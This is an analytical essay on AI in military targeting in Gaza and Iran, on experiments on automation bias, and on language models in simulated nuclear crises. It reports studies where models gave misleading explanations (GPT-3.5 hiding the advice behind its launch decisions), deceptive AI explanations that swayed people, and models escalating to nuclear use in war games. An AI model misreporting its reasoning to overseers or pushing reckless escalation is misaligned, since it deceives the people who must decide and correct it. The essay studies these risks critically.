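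The QOSHE article also describes both hallucination and spoofing as problems in which language models predict inaccurate patterns or facts. Spoofing normally means that an outsider feeds a system false signals, and it calls for a different defence. Engineers may reduce hallucinations by building a better model, but even a better model can reason correctly from forged data and reach a false conclusion. An AI system reading the Natanz controllers during the early attack could have reported normal pressure with high confidence. That report would have been honest but false, and if operators had asked the system to explain it, the system could only have cited the same 21 seconds of readings.

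## Human approval of AI-selected targets in Gaza and Iran

In the Gaza war and the US-Israeli war against Iran that began in February 2026, people approved strikes on targets that AI systems had helped to select. By several accounts, they approved some without looking at evidence they already had, so nobody had to falsify anything to keep the truth from them, as the attackers at Natanz had to do with the operators' readings. Most of these accounts come from unnamed officers and officials, and some of the central facts are still in dispute.

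### The Gospel and Lavender

The Israeli military keeps a "target bank", a list of coordinates for tunnels, weapons and people. According to a Washington Post investigation published in December 2024, analysts used to confirm each finding with at least two independent sources, and a senior officer and a military lawyer then had to validate the entry. Aviv Kohavi, a former chief of staff, said analysts had produced about 50 new targets a year in Gaza.

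The Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew) searches intercepted communications, satellite footage and social-network data and proposes coordinates for military targets. Kohavi said that it generated 100 targets a day. The Israeli military announced on 2 November 2023 that the Gospel had helped it bomb 12,000 targets, or more than 450 a day since the war began. Some of those targets presumably came from the existing target bank.

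Lavender, developed in 2020, scores people instead of places, estimating how likely a Palestinian is to belong to a militant group. The Post's sources said that a person's score could rise if they were in a WhatsApp group with a known militant, were named in Hamas files, or often changed their address and phone number. The last of these seems a poor clue in wartime, when ordinary families also have to move repeatedly.

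In both Gaza and Iran, the software recommends targets and a person decides whether to act on the recommendations. OPB's *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza* (2023) quotes Blaise Misztal, an American think-tank official whom Israeli intelligence had briefed, as saying that "this isn't just an automatic system" because an analyst reviews what it flags. The dispute is about how much review the analysts did.

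### Twenty seconds, or three minutes to five hours

The best-known figures come from an investigation by the journalist Yuval Abraham, which the magazine +972 and its Hebrew-language partner Local Call published in April 2024. He interviewed six Israeli intelligence officers who had worked with AI targeting during the war. In the passage reproduced by Longreads (2024), one source said that officers normally spent about 20 seconds on a target before authorising a bombing, to check only that the person marked by the AI system Lavender was male. They did so even though they knew that the system made what the army regarded as "errors" in about 10 per cent of cases. Early in the war, Abraham wrote, the army didn't require officers to examine the raw intelligence.

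The 20-second figure comes from one officer's account of the early stages of the war and should not be treated as an average. But if the account is right, the check could catch very few of the errors. It would stop a strike on a woman whom Lavender had marked by mistake, but never one on a man with only a loose connection to a militant, which is one of the errors Abraham describes.

The Israeli military rejects this account. According to The Conversation, it says analysts must carry out "independent examinations" of targets. The military told the Post that claims that its use of AI endangers lives were "off the mark", and that the tools had if anything reduced harm to civilians and made a human-led process more accurate. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) finds the two accounts at least partly compatible. Even if the software only gathers data, like a specialised search engine,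 that doesn't show whether anyone analysed the results before the strike. The army could have required an independent examination that some of its officers skipped.

Kahn and colleagues go further in the military's favour. They write that the early reports of review within seconds were "likely incorrect", citing the Post's investigation. The Post reports that vetting took between three minutes and five hours. But it also reports that at the start of the war the army began requiring only one piece of human-derived intelligence, instead of two, to confirm a Lavender prediction, and that some poorly trained soldiers attacked people without confirming the prediction at all. One person familiar with the work said that at times the only corroboration required was that the target was male.

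The Post's article is therefore good evidence that 20 seconds was not the norm everywhere, but it's hard to cite as a refutation. It also may not independently confirm the male-only check, because its anonymous source could be one of Abraham's. Review probably varied a great deal between units and between phases of the war.

### What an Israeli analyst could see and a commander could not

An Israeli analyst could double-click on a prediction to see the information behind it. Senior commanders could not check findings this way, because the reports they received did not indicate whether a finding came from an algorithm or a human source. "Everything was treated as the same," a former senior official told the Post, adding that even the person who wrote the report might not have known the difference. Shanahan warned that unattributed AI output could reach leaders in nuclear planning, and former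 Israeli officials say it reached commanders in conventional intelligence work.

Estimates of civilian harm had a similar problem. One soldier said his unit used connections to nearby phone towers to estimate how many residents remained in about 50 buildings in northern Gaza. If the estimated occupancy was 25 per cent or less, the software showed a green light and the building could go to a commander for a decision. The soldier objected that the method missed children without phones and people whose phones were switched off or out of power. Both errors make a building look emptier than it is. Even a commander who chose the 25 per cent limit carefully could not tell from a green light that the count was wrong.

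The analysts also lost some of their means of checking the AI's output. An internal audit found that some of the AI systems for processing Arabic failed to understand key slang, and Unit 8200, the signals-intelligence unit that built much of this technology, had cut its Arabic specialists in favour of engineers.

### Maven in the Iran war

American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the Iran war, or about one every 86 seconds. They relied heavily on the Maven Smart System, made by the American company Palantir. Maven combines more than 150 data feeds into one picture and lets staff manage an operation from choosing targets to commanding forces. Kahn and colleagues report that before 2026, 20 people using Maven in an Army corps performed about as well as a targeting cell of more than 2,000 had in the 2003 Iraq war.

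The Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), a Bloomberg investigation based on interviews with officials, is the fullest public account of Maven's role. Staff used to need hours to prepare a list of proposed targets and assess how each one served the operation's aims. Before the attack on Iran, Maven helped them do much of this work in several minutes. Maven is used after the first intelligence inputs and before the later stages of review, in a process that traditionally also involves imagery specialists, lawyers, commanders and launch crews. People still approved the strikes, but how long anyone then spent approving a target is not public.

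Less is known about the role of Claude, the model in the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon. Agahi writes that the American military used AI to analyse intelligence and identify potential targets in Iran, and links this to a Washington Post report about Anthropic's AI in the campaign. This doesn't establish which steps Claude performed inside Maven, or whether it handled any particular target.

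### The Minab school strike

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, two American Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. They killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children, according to the Bloomberg investigation. A letter from Senator Kaine's office (2026) also refers to over 150 civilian deaths.

Iranian figures are higher and differ slightly from one another. Associated Press (2026) traced how the count grew. Doctors at the local hospital estimated at least 108 bodies by the end of the first day and warned that this was probably too low. State media reported about 150 dead the next day and later 168. But according to CNN's *US strike likely hit a school in Iran due to outdated intelligence*, state media reported that at least 168 children and 14 teachers were killed, so it is unclear whether 168 counts all the dead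 or only the children.

Strong evidence indicates that the United States struck the school, though it has not publicly accepted responsibility and President Trump at one point suggested that Iran was to blame. The Intercept (2026) reports that the investigative group Bellingcat identified a Tomahawk in a video of a strike on the naval base beside the school, and that only the United States was using Tomahawks in the war. Officials involved in the Pentagon's internal investigation told Bloomberg that some personnel knew within hours that the strike was American.

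The school had once been part of that base. Satellite images show that by 2017 walls separated the two and they had separate entrances, and an image from 2018 shows painted walls, a football pitch and play markings. In 2019 an American analyst recorded changes at the site, but in a system that wasn't connected to the main targeting database. That database still listed the building as a Revolutionary Guard facility. The New York Times (2026) reported in March that, according to the preliminary investigation, Central Command staff had created the strike coordinates from outdated data supplied by the Defense Intelligence Agency.

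The Pentagon has not released its full report, and The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* says senior officials wanted to delay it until after the midterms at the earliest. Officials involved told Bloomberg that the report found several failures: old intelligence, rushed planning, cuts to the teams that work to prevent civilian harm, and too much reliance on the AI in Maven. Some Central Command staff had expected Maven to flag stale or inconsistent information, though it isn't clear why. Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying deficiencies in it, and that no evidence shows its software was at fault.

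A UN fact-finding mission concluded in September that there were reasonable grounds to believe the strike was a war crime. According to Bloomberg, the mission found that the United States had not taken every feasible step to check what the building was, and that this failure "went beyond negligence".

Agahi presents Minab as an example of the danger of relying on AI-generated assessments without verifying the intelligence behind them. There is good evidence that the intelligence was not verified, but the false assessment that the building was a military site came from an old database entry, not from an AI. Staff fed that entry into Maven with many others, and the building came out as a recommended target for the first day. According to the officials, AI contributed because people relied on it for a check that it did not make.

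### Could the approvers have known the data were old?

Three sources told CNN in July that senior commanders had bypassed warnings that the intelligence on potential targets in Iran was severely out of date. Two of the sources said the commanders did so for "expediency". The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) adds that the warnings were built into the Pentagon's platform for developing targets.

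This seems to conflict with Bloomberg's account, in which staff wrongly expected Maven to warn them. Both could be true if the alerts appeared in the database but not in Maven, or if the commanders who bypassed them were not the people who relied on Maven. The public reports don't settle this. If the alerts never reached some of the people reviewing the list, those people wrongly believed it had been checked. If the commanders did see the alerts, they overrode an accurate warning that the data were old, which would not be automation bias.

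The warning may also have been too general to help, because if it applied to many Iranian targets, it gave a commander no particular reason to stop at Minab. The useful evidence was a recent picture of the building. The play markings in the 2018 image would have made most people hesitate.

A civilian-harm team might have looked at such a picture, but Central Command's team had been cut from ten people to one, and no civilian-harm team reviewed the site. Bloomberg says it is unclear whether a review would have raised doubts, but these teams' job included mapping civilian buildings around a target, which would have given the approver evidence from outside the target file. A person familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that Palantir has since added software that re-examines the underlying intelligence for inconsistencies, and that it has already caught some anomalies. If so, automation could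 have helped here, provided it had access to better information than the old entry.

### How volume turns review into confirmation

Hill and Gerras (2026), two professors at the US Army War College writing in a personal capacity, explain rushed approval with a scene from the American sitcom *I Love Lucy*. Two women have to wrap chocolates on a conveyor belt that keeps getting faster, and they hide the ones they miss. The supervisor sees no unwrapped chocolates and orders the belt to speed up.

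They argue that AI produces recommendations faster than people can assess them, and that people cannot slow the pace. A backlog forms, and each delay makes the waiting recommendations more out of date. To clear it, officers may approve many recommendations as one decision, accept the machine's advice without the required scrutiny, or change the system's settings without permission so that it shows them less or handles more by itself. A human is still officially in the loop, but approving recommendations in bundles amounts to on-the-loop supervision.

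A Lavender user quoted in the essay said there were always "another 36,000 waiting". The Post reports that about 300 soldiers staffed the targeting centre early in the war. If they had divided 36,000 cases equally, each soldier would have needed roughly 600 hours at five hours per case, six hours at three minutes per case, or 40 minutes at 20 seconds per case. The soldiers had other work and not all of them vetted targets, so those who did would have been under more pressure than these figures suggest.

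Hill and Gerras offer no measurements. They expect overloaded officers to take shortcuts without permission, but in Gaza the army itself halved the corroboration it required, and in Iran, if CNN's sources are right, senior commanders bypassed the warnings.

This supports the main reply to their argument, which is that commanders set the thresholds. Kahn and colleagues write that the use of Lavender reflected the confidence levels that commanders accepted, and experts told +972 Magazine that the killing in Gaza resulted from concerted human decisions. Commanders also chose the pace. Officials told Bloomberg that the Trump administration demanded an overwhelming assault, which shortened the time for finalising targets. The school was a fixed building that had been separate from the base for about nine years, so the target itself did not require haste.

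The reply is right about who is responsible, but it doesn't restore the check on an individual strike. A commander who accepts an error rate of 10 per cent has made a policy decision, but the officer at the screen can't tell from that rate whether a particular man is one of the errors. The commander also needs an accurate error rate, which depends on somebody examining cases properly. If officers stop doing that, they stop finding errors, and the commander may not learn that the rate has risen.

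Hill and Gerras draw nearly the opposite lesson, that weapons able to kill without human approval are probably inevitable, and that an AI designed to weigh risks to people might make more compassionate choices than a human assisted by AI. Minab gives little support to this view, because an autonomous system working from the same database would have had the same false entry, with no chance of a person looking at the picture.

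### From thousands of strikes to one launch

A president deciding whether to launch nuclear weapons would not face a queue of 36,000 cases or the fatigue and boredom of approving dozens of targets a day, and would probably spend far more than 20 seconds on the decision. A tired officer's habits in Gaza therefore don't show that a president would also rubber-stamp a recommendation. A high volume of cases is more likely to affect the warning officers and analysts whose work reaches the president.

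Bundling applies much better to nuclear decisions. The president chooses between prepared options, and a single option can include many targets that other people selected long before. Nobody could check each entry in the few minutes available, so an outdated entry like the one for Minab could remain in a nuclear plan until the weapon was on its way. The president's position also resembles that of the Israeli commanders, who had more authority than the analysts but could see less of the evidence. A president briefed by telephone sees even less than those commanders did.

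American and Israeli commanders dropped checks even though they largely set their own deadlines and could have slowed down and struck fewer targets. This isn't reassuring, because a president considering launch on warning faces a deadline set by the reported missiles, which makes it harder to insist on another look.

The reply about thresholds is much weaker for a nuclear launch. A military can accept an error rate across thousands of conventional strikes, however terrible each error is, and tighten its rules when it discovers them. Palantir could add a check after Minab. Nobody can estimate from past nuclear attacks how often a warning of one is right, and after a mistaken launch there might be no chance to improve the procedure.

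Conventional strikes on nuclear forces would resemble the Iran campaign more closely. The New Republic describes growing American interest in "left of launch" operations, which aim to stop an adversary's missiles before they take off, by sabotage, cyberattack or air strikes. AI could help find the launchers, and officers could then approve the strikes from a list, as they did in Iran. A mistake could convince a nuclear-armed state that its arsenal was under attack, even though no president had decided to use nuclear weapons. Better analysis could also prevent such a mistake. Officials at Rhombus Power, the prediction company mentioned earlier, say that their company's product helped calm a flare-up between India and Pakistan by recognising that some Pakistani military activity was not preparation for nuclear use, though it might have looked like it.

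## Experiments on whether people catch a wrong machine

The accounts from Gaza and Iran can't show how often people accept a wrong recommendation, because outsiders rarely learn which recommendations were wrong or what the approving officer looked at. In an experiment, researchers decide when the machine is wrong and count how many people follow it. Few such experiments have used military participants or anything resembling a nuclear warning, and the closest ones gave participants the means to find the right answer themselves.

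### West Point cadets and unfamiliar aircraft

Kahn and colleagues tested cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, in May 2025. They emailed 529 cadets in a compulsory international relations course, and 236 completed the survey for a very small bonus in course marks. For comparison, they used responses from 702 people in a nine-country survey that two of the researchers had run in 2022. These people were aged 25 or under and had attended university.

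Participants had to decide whether an aircraft in a picture belonged to their own country's military or an adversary's. They compared three features with a guide: the taper of the wings, the shape of the wing tips and the shape of the tail. After five practice rounds with feedback and no time limit, they identified ten more aircraft, with 10 or 7 seconds for each. The last five were harder, and one of the features could be completely hidden in them.

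After most answers, participants received advice from a supposed team member and could then change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the adviser was an AI algorithm or a human analyst, whether it had "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still in testing, and whether the advice was right. In roughly one round in nine, participants read that their team could not reach them, and their first answer was final.

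| | Public | Cadets |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Right answers in practice | 52% | 77% |
| Changed their answer after advice | 11.6% | 6.5% |
| – after advice from an AI | 12.1% | 6.5% |
| – after advice from a human analyst | 11.1% | 6.1% |
| – when the adviser was well tested | 11.7% | 8.5% |
| – when the adviser was still in testing | 11.4% | 4.6% |
| Switched to a wrong answer from the AI, as a share of the easier rounds with AI advice | 9.0% | 3.9% |
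| The same, in rounds where the AI was wrong (model estimate) | 18.2% | 8.3% |
| Did not switch when the AI was right, as a share of the easier rounds with AI advice | 45.1% | 44.4% |

The cadets changed their answers about half as often as the public. They were nearly twice as likely to switch when the adviser was well tested as when it was still in testing, while the public switched at about the same rate for both. Whether the adviser was a human or an AI made little difference to either group. The paper's summary tables also show the cadets switching less, but they give higher overall rates than the text, 23 per cent for the public and 14 per cent for the cadets. It's unclear why the figures differ.

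Kahn and colleagues scored automation bias as switching to a wrong answer that the AI had given. Their headline figures of 9.0 per cent for the public and 3.9 per cent for cadets understate how often this happened when the AI was wrong, because its advice was right in about half of the rounds they counted. The model estimates of 18.2 and 8.3 per cent correct for that, but they still include people whose first answer was already wrong. If participants were as accurate in these rounds as in practice, roughly a third of the public and a tenth of the cadets who started with the right answer abandoned it. This estimate is rough, but it is closer to what matters for a launch decision, which is whether someone who has the right answer will keep it.

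The public's practice score complicates the comparison. They got 52 per cent right, when guessing between the two possible answers would give 50. Many of them evidently couldn't tell the aircraft apart even with unlimited time. It seems harsh to call it a bias when someone who is guessing takes the advice of a system described as extensively tested.

The figures for algorithm aversion have a more serious problem. Kahn and colleagues conclude that both groups rejected right advice far more often than they followed wrong advice. But someone who correctly called an aircraft friendly, heard the AI agree and kept the answer apparently counts as having rejected right advice. With 702 people, five easier rounds each and AI advice in four rounds out of nine, there would be about 1,560 easier rounds with advice. The paper scores 1,592, so it can't have excluded many in which the AI agreed with the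 participant. Under this scoring, a group that never changed an answer would score about 50 per cent for aversion. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure can't separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's first answer. The experiment is decent evidence that cadets follow wrong advice less often than the public does, but it provides very little evidence on whether they reject right advice.

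The paper attributes the cadets' better performance to training. West Point teaches cadets about decision-making and the responsible use of AI. The cadets knew more about AI than the public did, and they were less inclined to believe that it is more accurate than people. This explanation is plausible, but the paper acknowledges that it can't prove it, and one result counts against the part about AI knowledge. In the statistical model, none of background in AI, attitudes to it, or accuracy during practice predicted who would follow wrong advice, but being at West Point still did. General military training, the way the academy selects its students, or the three years between the two surveys might explain this.

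### The nine-country survey

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023), a preprint of an article published the following year, reported the full survey behind the public sample. The survey covered about 9,000 adults, 1,000 each from Australia, Britain, China, France, Japan, Russia, South Korea, Sweden and the United States.

The hypothesis was that people who know nothing about AI would distrust it, people who know a little would trust it too much, and people who know a lot would fall in between. The results roughly followed this curve. After advice from an AI, the estimated chance of switching was 20 per cent for people with the least background in AI, peaked at 25 per cent for those with somewhat more, and fell to 16 per cent for those with the most. Three-quarters of the participants scored below about 0.31 on the index of AI background, where the highest recorded score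 was 0.86, so the final drop depends on a fairly small number of people.

Confidence in one's own ability also affected how often people switched their answers after AI advice. People who had got every practice aircraft right switched 18 per cent of the time, while those who had got none right switched over 25 per cent of the time. Evidence that the AI had been well tested mainly influenced people who already trusted AI in general.

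These figures count any change of answer, including changes from wrong to right, so a higher switching rate does not necessarily mean more automation bias, despite the paper's title. The appendix has a more informative comparison. Among people who had done poorly during practice, those with more background in AI made better use of its advice, and their accuracy rose from around 50 per cent to nearly 70.

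Horowitz and Kahn defended their use of ordinary adults by arguing that there was no reason to expect military personnel to perform this task differently. The West Point results have since provided a reason, so rates from the general public probably overstate how often trained officers would follow a wrong machine on a task like this.

### A false warning about North Korea

A student tested 113 people for an undergraduate thesis in a situation closer to Petrov's, in which an AI warned of a nuclear attack but data that people could read themselves indicated otherwise. Participants went through five imaginary crises between the United States and North Korea. In each, they had 1 minute and 45 seconds to read 25 early-warning indicators, estimate the chance that North Korea would launch, and decide whether to launch a pre-emptive nuclear strike. After each of the first four, they learned whether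 North Korea had launched.

One group saw only the indicators. The others also saw a risk assessment that they believed came from a language model trained on military data, though the student had written it for the experiment. Some of these participants saw sensible assessments in all four crises, while the rest saw one that wrongly rated an obviously low-risk situation as very dangerous.

In the fifth crisis the indicators did not suggest a high risk, but the AI put the chance of a North Korean launch at 67 per cent and recommended striking first. Among participants whose AI had never failed, 31.4 per cent launched, compared with 8.8 per cent of those without an AI and 9.1 per cent of those who had seen their AI fail. The AI used the same 25 indicators the participants had just read, so it gave them no new facts.

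The percentages fit 11 launches among 35 people, 3 among 34 and 4 among 44. The result therefore depends on about eight additional launches, and the true effect could be considerably smaller or larger. The AI's risk estimate may also have mattered. Across all the crises, participants tended to launch once their own estimate of the risk passed about 61 per cent, so anyone who simply adopted the AI's figure would have exceeded that threshold.

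Encouragingly, seeing one failure in training brought participants' launches back to the level of people with no AI. But the only warning in the final test was false, so the experiment can't show whether the same people would also have dismissed a true one, a mistake that would worry a warning centre.

The experiment had other limitations. About two-thirds of the participants reported no relevant expertise, and there was only one test crisis. No group received the same assessment from a human analyst, so participants may have followed the AI because of its good record, and might have followed a human with the same record. Their decision also differed from Petrov's, because they were predicting an attack and could start a war, while he had to judge whether missiles were already flying and could not launch any himself.

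In a follow-up, the student put the same crises to two language models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, ten times in each condition. Without AI advice, neither launched in the fifth crisis. With advice from an AI that had never failed, GPT-3.5 launched in nine runs out of ten and GPT-4 in four. In five of GPT-3.5's nine launches, its explanation left out the advice and described the indicators themselves as dangerous, so a person reading it would have thought that the raw data supported a strike. Both models are long out of date and the runs were few, but the result is a reason not to assume that a second AI checking the first one's output would be more sceptical than a person.

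### What participants could check for themselves

Kahn and colleagues scored automation bias only in the easier rounds, where participants could confirm the right answer by comparing the picture with the guide. They left out the rounds with a completely hidden feature because nobody could tell whether the advice was right. This is a sensible way to measure bias, but it excludes the rounds that most resemble the position of a president, who hears about the missiles on a call and has no picture to compare with a guide.

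In the nine-country survey, people seemed to rely more on AI advice when they could see less. They changed their answers after receiving it about 3.5 percentage points more often in the harder rounds than in the easier ones. That is reasonable if the adviser is reliable, but in this experiment the advice was right only about half the time, and the participants had no way to know that.

Participants in the North Korea experiment could similarly read every indicator, and the indicators reached them without passing through the AI. Both designs therefore test whether people pay attention to evidence they already have. This matters because the officer beside the captain of the Vincennes did not look at his own console. The experiments don't measure how well people resist a machine that controls what they see, and there is no reason to think that a careful cadet would do better than a careless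 one against a display showing falsified data. The error rate with a deceptive warning system could be far higher than the 8.3 per cent found at West Point.

### Advisers that argue for the wrong answer

Experiments on misleading AI advice come closer to this case, although none of them concerns weapons. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, had people answer questions about physics, probability, logic and facts, then discuss five of them with an AI assistant instructed to argue for a particular answer. The questions were deliberately hard. Students in a trial run got 47 per cent right with two options to choose from, so most participants had little to rely on beyond their own reasoning and the assistant's arguments.

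When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, an assistant that had always been right persuaded them 67 per cent of the time, and one that had always been wrong 21 per cent. Without that feedback, they couldn't tell the two apart. The assistant that was always right persuaded them 38 per cent of the time and the one that was always wrong 48 per cent, which the paper treats as equally persuasive. Trust started high and fell only when people saw evidence of mistakes.

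This is a problem for a warning system because officers can presumably learn from routine launches whether the software describes ordinary missiles correctly, but they cannot learn in advance how it behaves when it reports a mass attack.

Feedback also has a drawback when the adviser is honest until a lie becomes useful. In one of the experiments, 24 students had four conversations with an assistant that was right every time, and then a fifth in which it argued for a false answer. Their confidence moved towards the false answer by an average of 46 points, though the group was small and the last question was the one they had felt least sure about. Feedback had protected people from a consistently bad assistant, but here it had shown them that the assistant was right every time before the lie. The participants in the North Korea experiment who launched most often had also been dealing with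 an AI that had never been wrong.

Asking a machine to explain itself may not help people much in catching its errors. Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI*, had 1,192 Americans rate statements on a five-point scale from definitely false to definitely true, before and after an AI told them whether each one was true. When the AI called a false news headline true, belief in it rose by 0.71 points, and a made-up explanation added another 0.32. When the AI called a true headline false, belief fell by 1.72 points, and an explanation lowered it by another 0.72.

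The deceptive explanations also changed people's ratings more than honest ones did. This may be partly because people who already lean towards the truth have less room to shift their ratings when an honest system agrees with them. The study mislabeled one of its trivia examples. It treated the claim that an aircraft's black box is black as true and the explanation that it is painted bright orange as deceptive, but flight recorders are orange. The results for headlines don't depend on that example.

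Danry and colleagues found no sign that people who did better on a test of careful thinking were less swayed by deceptive explanations. People who considered themselves knowledgeable about a false headline were slightly more likely to believe it after reading one. Participants were less convinced by explanations that would not support the conclusion even if true. But the explanations were written by GPT-3, which is primitive by current standards, and a better model would presumably leave fewer gaps in its logic. *When AI Persuades* (2026) treats misleading explanations as a kind of attack on the decision-maker, and reports that persuasive ones can keep trust high even when the AI's answer is wrong.

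Newer models are much more persuasive. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with several kinds of human persuader in nearly 19,000 text conversations. On questions of British policy, AI shifted people's views 4.6 percentage points further than elite competitive debaters did, even though the debaters had chosen the topics and researched them in advance. It beat professional fundraisers by 5.9 points and was more than three times as effective at getting people to give real money to charity.

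The AI's advantage seems to come from volume. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers held the AI to human length and speed, it only tied with debaters who had received coaching. Conversations with more factual claims tended to be more persuasive, and inaccurate claims worked about as well as accurate ones. People could hardly tell the difference, since the share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no correlation (0.05) with people's sense that the persuader had lied or made things up.

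That last finding bears most directly on honest reporting, but the setting was very different from a warning centre. People were forming opinions on policy, where there is often no right answer, in conversations that typically lasted 14 minutes. On Blair's timetable a president has about seven minutes to deliberate, and wouldn't spend them talking to an AI system. The system could more realistically persuade an analyst who questions it while preparing an assessment. Most of the effect on opinions had worn off when the researchers contacted people again, typically ten months later, but that would be too late for a decision that takes minutes and can't be undone.

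### From a survey to a warning centre

All of these experiments used students and online volunteers in place of officers. The West Point cadets were the most similar to missile-warning officers, but they were taking an introductory course, and an officer with years of experience might be better at spotting an odd report. However, that officer may also have watched the same system be right for years. A review cited by Kahn and colleagues found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied. This suggests that if the software improved, people would be more likely to miss each remaining mistake.

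Participants at West Point had little at stake, since the bonus was for completing the survey, not for correct answers, and the Korean crisis was imaginary. Real danger would probably make people more careful, and many would be far more reluctant to use a nuclear weapon than to click on a button marked "launch". But stress and overload can also make people rely on a machine. Nobody knows which effect would be stronger, so the experimental rates are better used to compare conditions, such as an AI with a perfect record and one that has failed, than to predict how often a real officer would be fooled.

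Besides accepting bad advice, people can fail to act because a machine has raised no alarm. Some staff at Central Command reportedly made this kind of mistake over the school in Minab, when they expected Maven to flag old data. The West Point experiment could not measure such mistakes, because participants could revise an answer only after receiving advice.

Each participant also decided alone, without passing a judgement up to anyone else. A real warning passes through several people, who might catch one another's mistakes, as the command posts did in 1980, or repeat them, as the officers on the Vincennes did. Someone who overrides an AI in a survey doesn't have to justify it to a superior or persuade a general who is looking at the same alarming display. The experiments therefore don't show how much of a person's doubt would reach the president and how much would get lost on the way, as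 Petrov's apparently did.

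## Experiments on what AI systems recommend in nuclear crises and what they report to their superiors

In most of the experiments on people, researchers decided in advance whether the machine's advice would be right or wrong. Other researchers have let language models produce their own advice. They give the models a simulated crisis or an ordinary office job, then record what the models recommend and what they tell the person in charge. Bad recommendations and bad reports are separate problems. A president can refuse a reckless recommendation, but a false report changes what the president believes is happening.

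### Simulated crises between two nuclear powers

Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, put five now-obsolete models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, in charge of eight imaginary nations for 14 simulated days. All five escalated in ways that were hard to predict, and in rare cases a nation used nuclear weapons.

Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, used newer models and a more elaborate game. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played 21 games against each other and against copies of themselves, each leading one of two fictional nuclear powers. Every turn, a model had to assess the situation, forecast the rival's next move, announce an intended action and choose an actual one, which did not have to match the announcement. The options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Payne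 ranked them on a scale that ended at 1,000, but the models saw only verbal descriptions. Occasionally, a random accident replaced the chosen action with a more aggressive one, and only the side that had the accident knew it was an accident.

He reports tactical nuclear use in 95 per cent of the games, or all but one. In the exception, GPT-5.2 played itself for 40 turns and never went beyond nuclear alerts and posturing. The figure may be a little high, because it appears to count every action from 450 upwards, where tactical use begins, and some higher options are only threats. Claude described one of them, at 850, as "staying below actual nuclear use".

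All-out nuclear war occurred three times, and Gemini chose it once. In the other two cases, GPT-5.2 chose a less extreme action, a final nuclear warning in one and an expanded nuclear campaign in the other, but the accident rule turned both into all-out war. Several of the paper's footnotes still describe these two outcomes as GPT-5.2's choices.

Some scenarios had a deadline and others did not. The table leaves out the games in which a model played itself.

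| Model | Games won without a deadline | Games won with a deadline |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 |

GPT-5.2 changed the most, crossing the tactical nuclear threshold in 17 per cent of games without a deadline and in every game with one. Developers train models by rewarding the kind of answers that human raters prefer. Payne suggests that this may have given GPT-5.2 a high threshold for escalation but not an absolute limit, and that certain defeat then pushed it over the threshold. He acknowledges that nobody outside OpenAI can prove this.

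A leader deciding whether to launch on warning also faces a deadline, so this result has more bearing on a real launch decision than the others. But the deadlines came with particular scenarios, such as a regime fighting for survival and a fear of a first strike, and the higher stakes may have caused some of the change. Payne says he can't fully separate the effect of the deadlines from that of the stakes. The samples are also small, at four and eight games. Even so, the same model looked peaceful in one set of scenarios and crossed the nuclear threshold in every game of the other, so testing it only on the first set would have given a badly misleading picture of its behavior.

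The game's design pushed the models towards force. Their briefing described one of the two leaders as "unpredictable", so Gemini was partly playing that character when it wrote that its reputation for unpredictability was a tool. In one scenario, the rising power was told that its opportunity might not come again. No model ever chose any of the eight options that conceded something to the rival, which Payne finds "somewhat alarming". But the game had a winner even when time ran out, which may have discouraged concessions.

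*Age of LLM* (Ricci, 2026) is a clearer example of rules producing the result. Fifteen models played 54 matches of a simple strategy game, and nuclear launches decided 85 per cent of them. Launches were secret and simultaneous, and a side that launched alone won outright. Ricci concludes that these rules largely explain the pattern of one-sided launches, and that the pattern does not show that the models failed to understand deterrence.

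The models' forecasts in Payne's games resemble an intelligence analyst's work more than their decisions do. The models predicted each other fairly well in games without a deadline, but sometimes badly in games with one. In one 12-turn game, Claude was close to total victory on turn 11 and interpreted GPT-5.2's restraint as weakening resolve. GPT-5.2 then threatened a strategic nuclear strike and won. Payne may be judging another forecast too harshly. Gemini predicted a nuclear threat shortly before an all-out strike destroyed it. But GPT-5.2 had chosen only a final warning on that turn, and the game's accident rule turned it into a strike, so Gemini's forecast of GPT-5.2's choice was nearly right.

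### One question, asked five times

In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) asked eight models what a state should do in 151 scenarios, without placing them in a contest. Two specialists in international relations wrote the scenarios, 76 of which were about escalation in a crisis. In those 76, a model could recommend not escalating, threatening conventional force, using conventional force, threatening nuclear force, or using nuclear force. The researchers varied which real state was making the decision, and to some versions they added sentences about a threat to the state's survival and a possible nuclear strike. Each model answered each of the resulting 9,514 prompts five times, giving 380,560 answers.

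The share of escalation answers that included a nuclear option ranged from 8 per cent for ERNIE to 23 per cent for GLM, both Chinese models. Nearly all of these were threats. Each model recommended using a nuclear weapon in less than 2 per cent of its answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did.

Nuclear use was far more common in Payne's study, where it occurred in almost all games, even though GPT-5.2 took part in both studies. Part of the difference arises because each game involves many choices. Payne's games lasted about 16 turns on average, so the two sides together made about 31 choices. If each choice carried an independent 2 per cent chance of nuclear use, nearly half of the games would include it at least once. The rest of the difference probably comes from facing an opponent that keeps escalating, and from the need to win. A real crisis also involves a series of decisions against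 an opponent, so a low rate per answer can still add up to a high risk over the whole crisis.

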